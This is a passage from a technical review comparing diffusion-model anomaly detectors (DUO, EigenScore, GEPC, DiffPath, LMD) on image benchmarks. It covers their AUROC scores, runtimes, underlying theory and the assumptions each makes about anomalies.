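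Shoushtari and colleagues report a higher average, 0.869, as their main result, but they tuned the noise levels separately for each pair of normal and anomalous datasets, using validation images that included 500 anomalies. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and faces as the anomalies, tuning raised the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.700. The 0.838 in the DUO study is close to the result without tuning, so DUO's lead of 6 points is a fair measure for users who have no known anomalies to tune on.

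Both studies found that sensitivity is less useful when the noise is very heavy. Javid and colleagues correctly show that, as the noise grows, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the training data for every input, so it no longer distinguishes anomalies from normal inputs. Shoushtari and colleagues instead offer a proof that all the eigenvalues approach the noise variance. This cannot be right, because the average posterior variance never exceeds the variance of the training data, however strong the noise.

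### GEPC and consistency under rotations and flips

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, February 2026) checks whether the denoiser treats an image and its flipped, rotated or shifted copy consistently. The method adds noise to an image, transforms the noisy image, runs it through the network and undoes the transformation on the output. It then compares the result with the output for the untransformed image. The transformations are two flips, two rotations and two one-pixel shifts. The basic score divides the squared difference by the squared size of the untransformed image's output, then averages over the transformations and two noise levels.

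If a transformation leaves the distribution of normal images unchanged, an ideal model's two outputs agree exactly. Training enforces this agreement only near the training data, so the outputs may disagree for anomalies. The study's simplest example uses a bell curve centred away from zero and reverses the sign of the input. It does not demonstrate this effect, because the disagreement is the same for every input. The disagreement therefore distinguishes one model from another but cannot flag an individual anomaly.

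Rouzoumka and colleagues tested GEPC with one model trained on faces, even when the normal data were photographs or house numbers. GEPC averaged an AUROC of 0.908 on nine dataset pairs. It scored at least 0.999 on all three pairs with faces as the normal data, but only 0.554 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. DiffPath and an older method, MSMA, averaged slightly higher with the same model, at 0.918 and 0.928.

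The DUO study reports an average of only 0.784 for GEPC, partly because it adds three difficult pairs with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. On the nine pairs in both studies, its figures average 0.856 for GEPC and 0.969 for DUO.

GEPC has the advantage of mapping where the disagreement occurs. When Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a model trained on ordinary photographs to radar images of the sea, the disagreement stayed low over open water and rose at ships and their wakes.

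It is also fast. Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one graphics processor, including LMD, which masks parts of an image and fills them in with a diffusion model. The AUROCs are averages over the twelve pairs.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Passes through the network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
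| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |

DUO needs 192 passes (two for each of 32 directions at three noise levels), plus five for the reconstruction error. These passes are independent, so the processor can run many at once, and DUO therefore takes no longer than DiffPath, whose ten passes must run in sequence. EigenScore refines its directions in successive rounds and takes more than 30 times as long as DUO.

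### Inner features in GANs and in diffusion models

Like AnoGAN, DUO adds a term based on the inner features of a network trained only on normal data to an error measured at the output. AnoGAN adds to its pixel error the distance between the discriminator features of an input and those of its copy, which vanishes when the copy is perfect. DUO's term measures how much the features change when the noisy input changes slightly. It does not involve the copy, so it can be high even for an input that the denoiser recovers perfectly. It also does not compare the input's features with those of the training data, as a code distance would. Javid and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals $x$ for normal inputs between 0 and 1, and $2(x - 2)$ for anomalies between 2 and 2.5. If the inputs in each group are spread evenly, the feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups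 and cannot distinguish them. The slope is 1 for every normal input and 2 for every anomaly, so sensitivity separates the groups perfectly.

Output sensitivity helps detect anomalies only if it varies between inputs. In the line example, the best denoiser is linear, so its output sensitivity is the same at A, B and C and cannot distinguish them.

The two kinds of feature term also differ in how much they repeat the reconstruction error. AnoGAN's two terms are probably strongly correlated. In DUO, the correlation on normal images was between −0.10 and −0.37 across the four collections, so the second term can add much more information.

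### Assumptions about the anomalies

DUO trains on normal data alone and uses no known anomalies, but its use of rotated and upside-down images is an assumption about what anomalies are like. These images determine the weight $\gamma$ and the layer at which DUO measures sensitivity. Javid and colleagues choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates the transformed copies from the originals, as measured by AUROC. The chosen layer reached an AUROC of 0.97 on portraits but only 0.69 on house numbers.

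GEPC assumes that normal data still looks normal when rotated or flipped, whereas DUO treats the transformed data as anomalous. DUO's approach suits faces, which look unusual upside down. But a rotated microscope image of scattered cells is as normal as the original, so comparing the two would help little in choosing DUO's layer or weight. Rouzoumka and colleagues acknowledge that GEPC may do worse on data without the expected symmetries and would then need other transformations.

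Rotations make no sense for some kinds of data. When Javid and colleagues applied DUO to recorded movements of simulated robots, they had to invent other artificial anomalies, such as recordings with added noise, shuffled time steps or reversed time. DUO then detected random movements almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. But when the normal data were a mixture of recordings from a controller's training, it barely detected movements of medium skill (AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58), which resemble part of that mixture.

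DUO keeps the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among normal images, relative to its average. This makes the score steadier on normal data, but it also assumes that sensitivity at those levels responds to anomalies, which it may not. The candidate levels exclude heavy noise, where sensitivity should stop being useful according to the theory.

To see how much these choices matter, Javid and colleagues also used real anomalies to choose the layer and noise levels. The known anomalies were faces for three of the collections and CIFAR-10 photographs when faces were the normal data. The average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, which they take as a sign that better selection could still improve DUO. But all the gain came from the four pairs in which the test anomalies belonged to the same collection as the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, for example, the AUROC for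 faces rose from 0.544 to 0.769. On the other eight pairs, the average went from 0.918 to 0.917. The best layer and noise levels evidently depend on the kind of anomaly, so known anomalies of one kind may not help find another.
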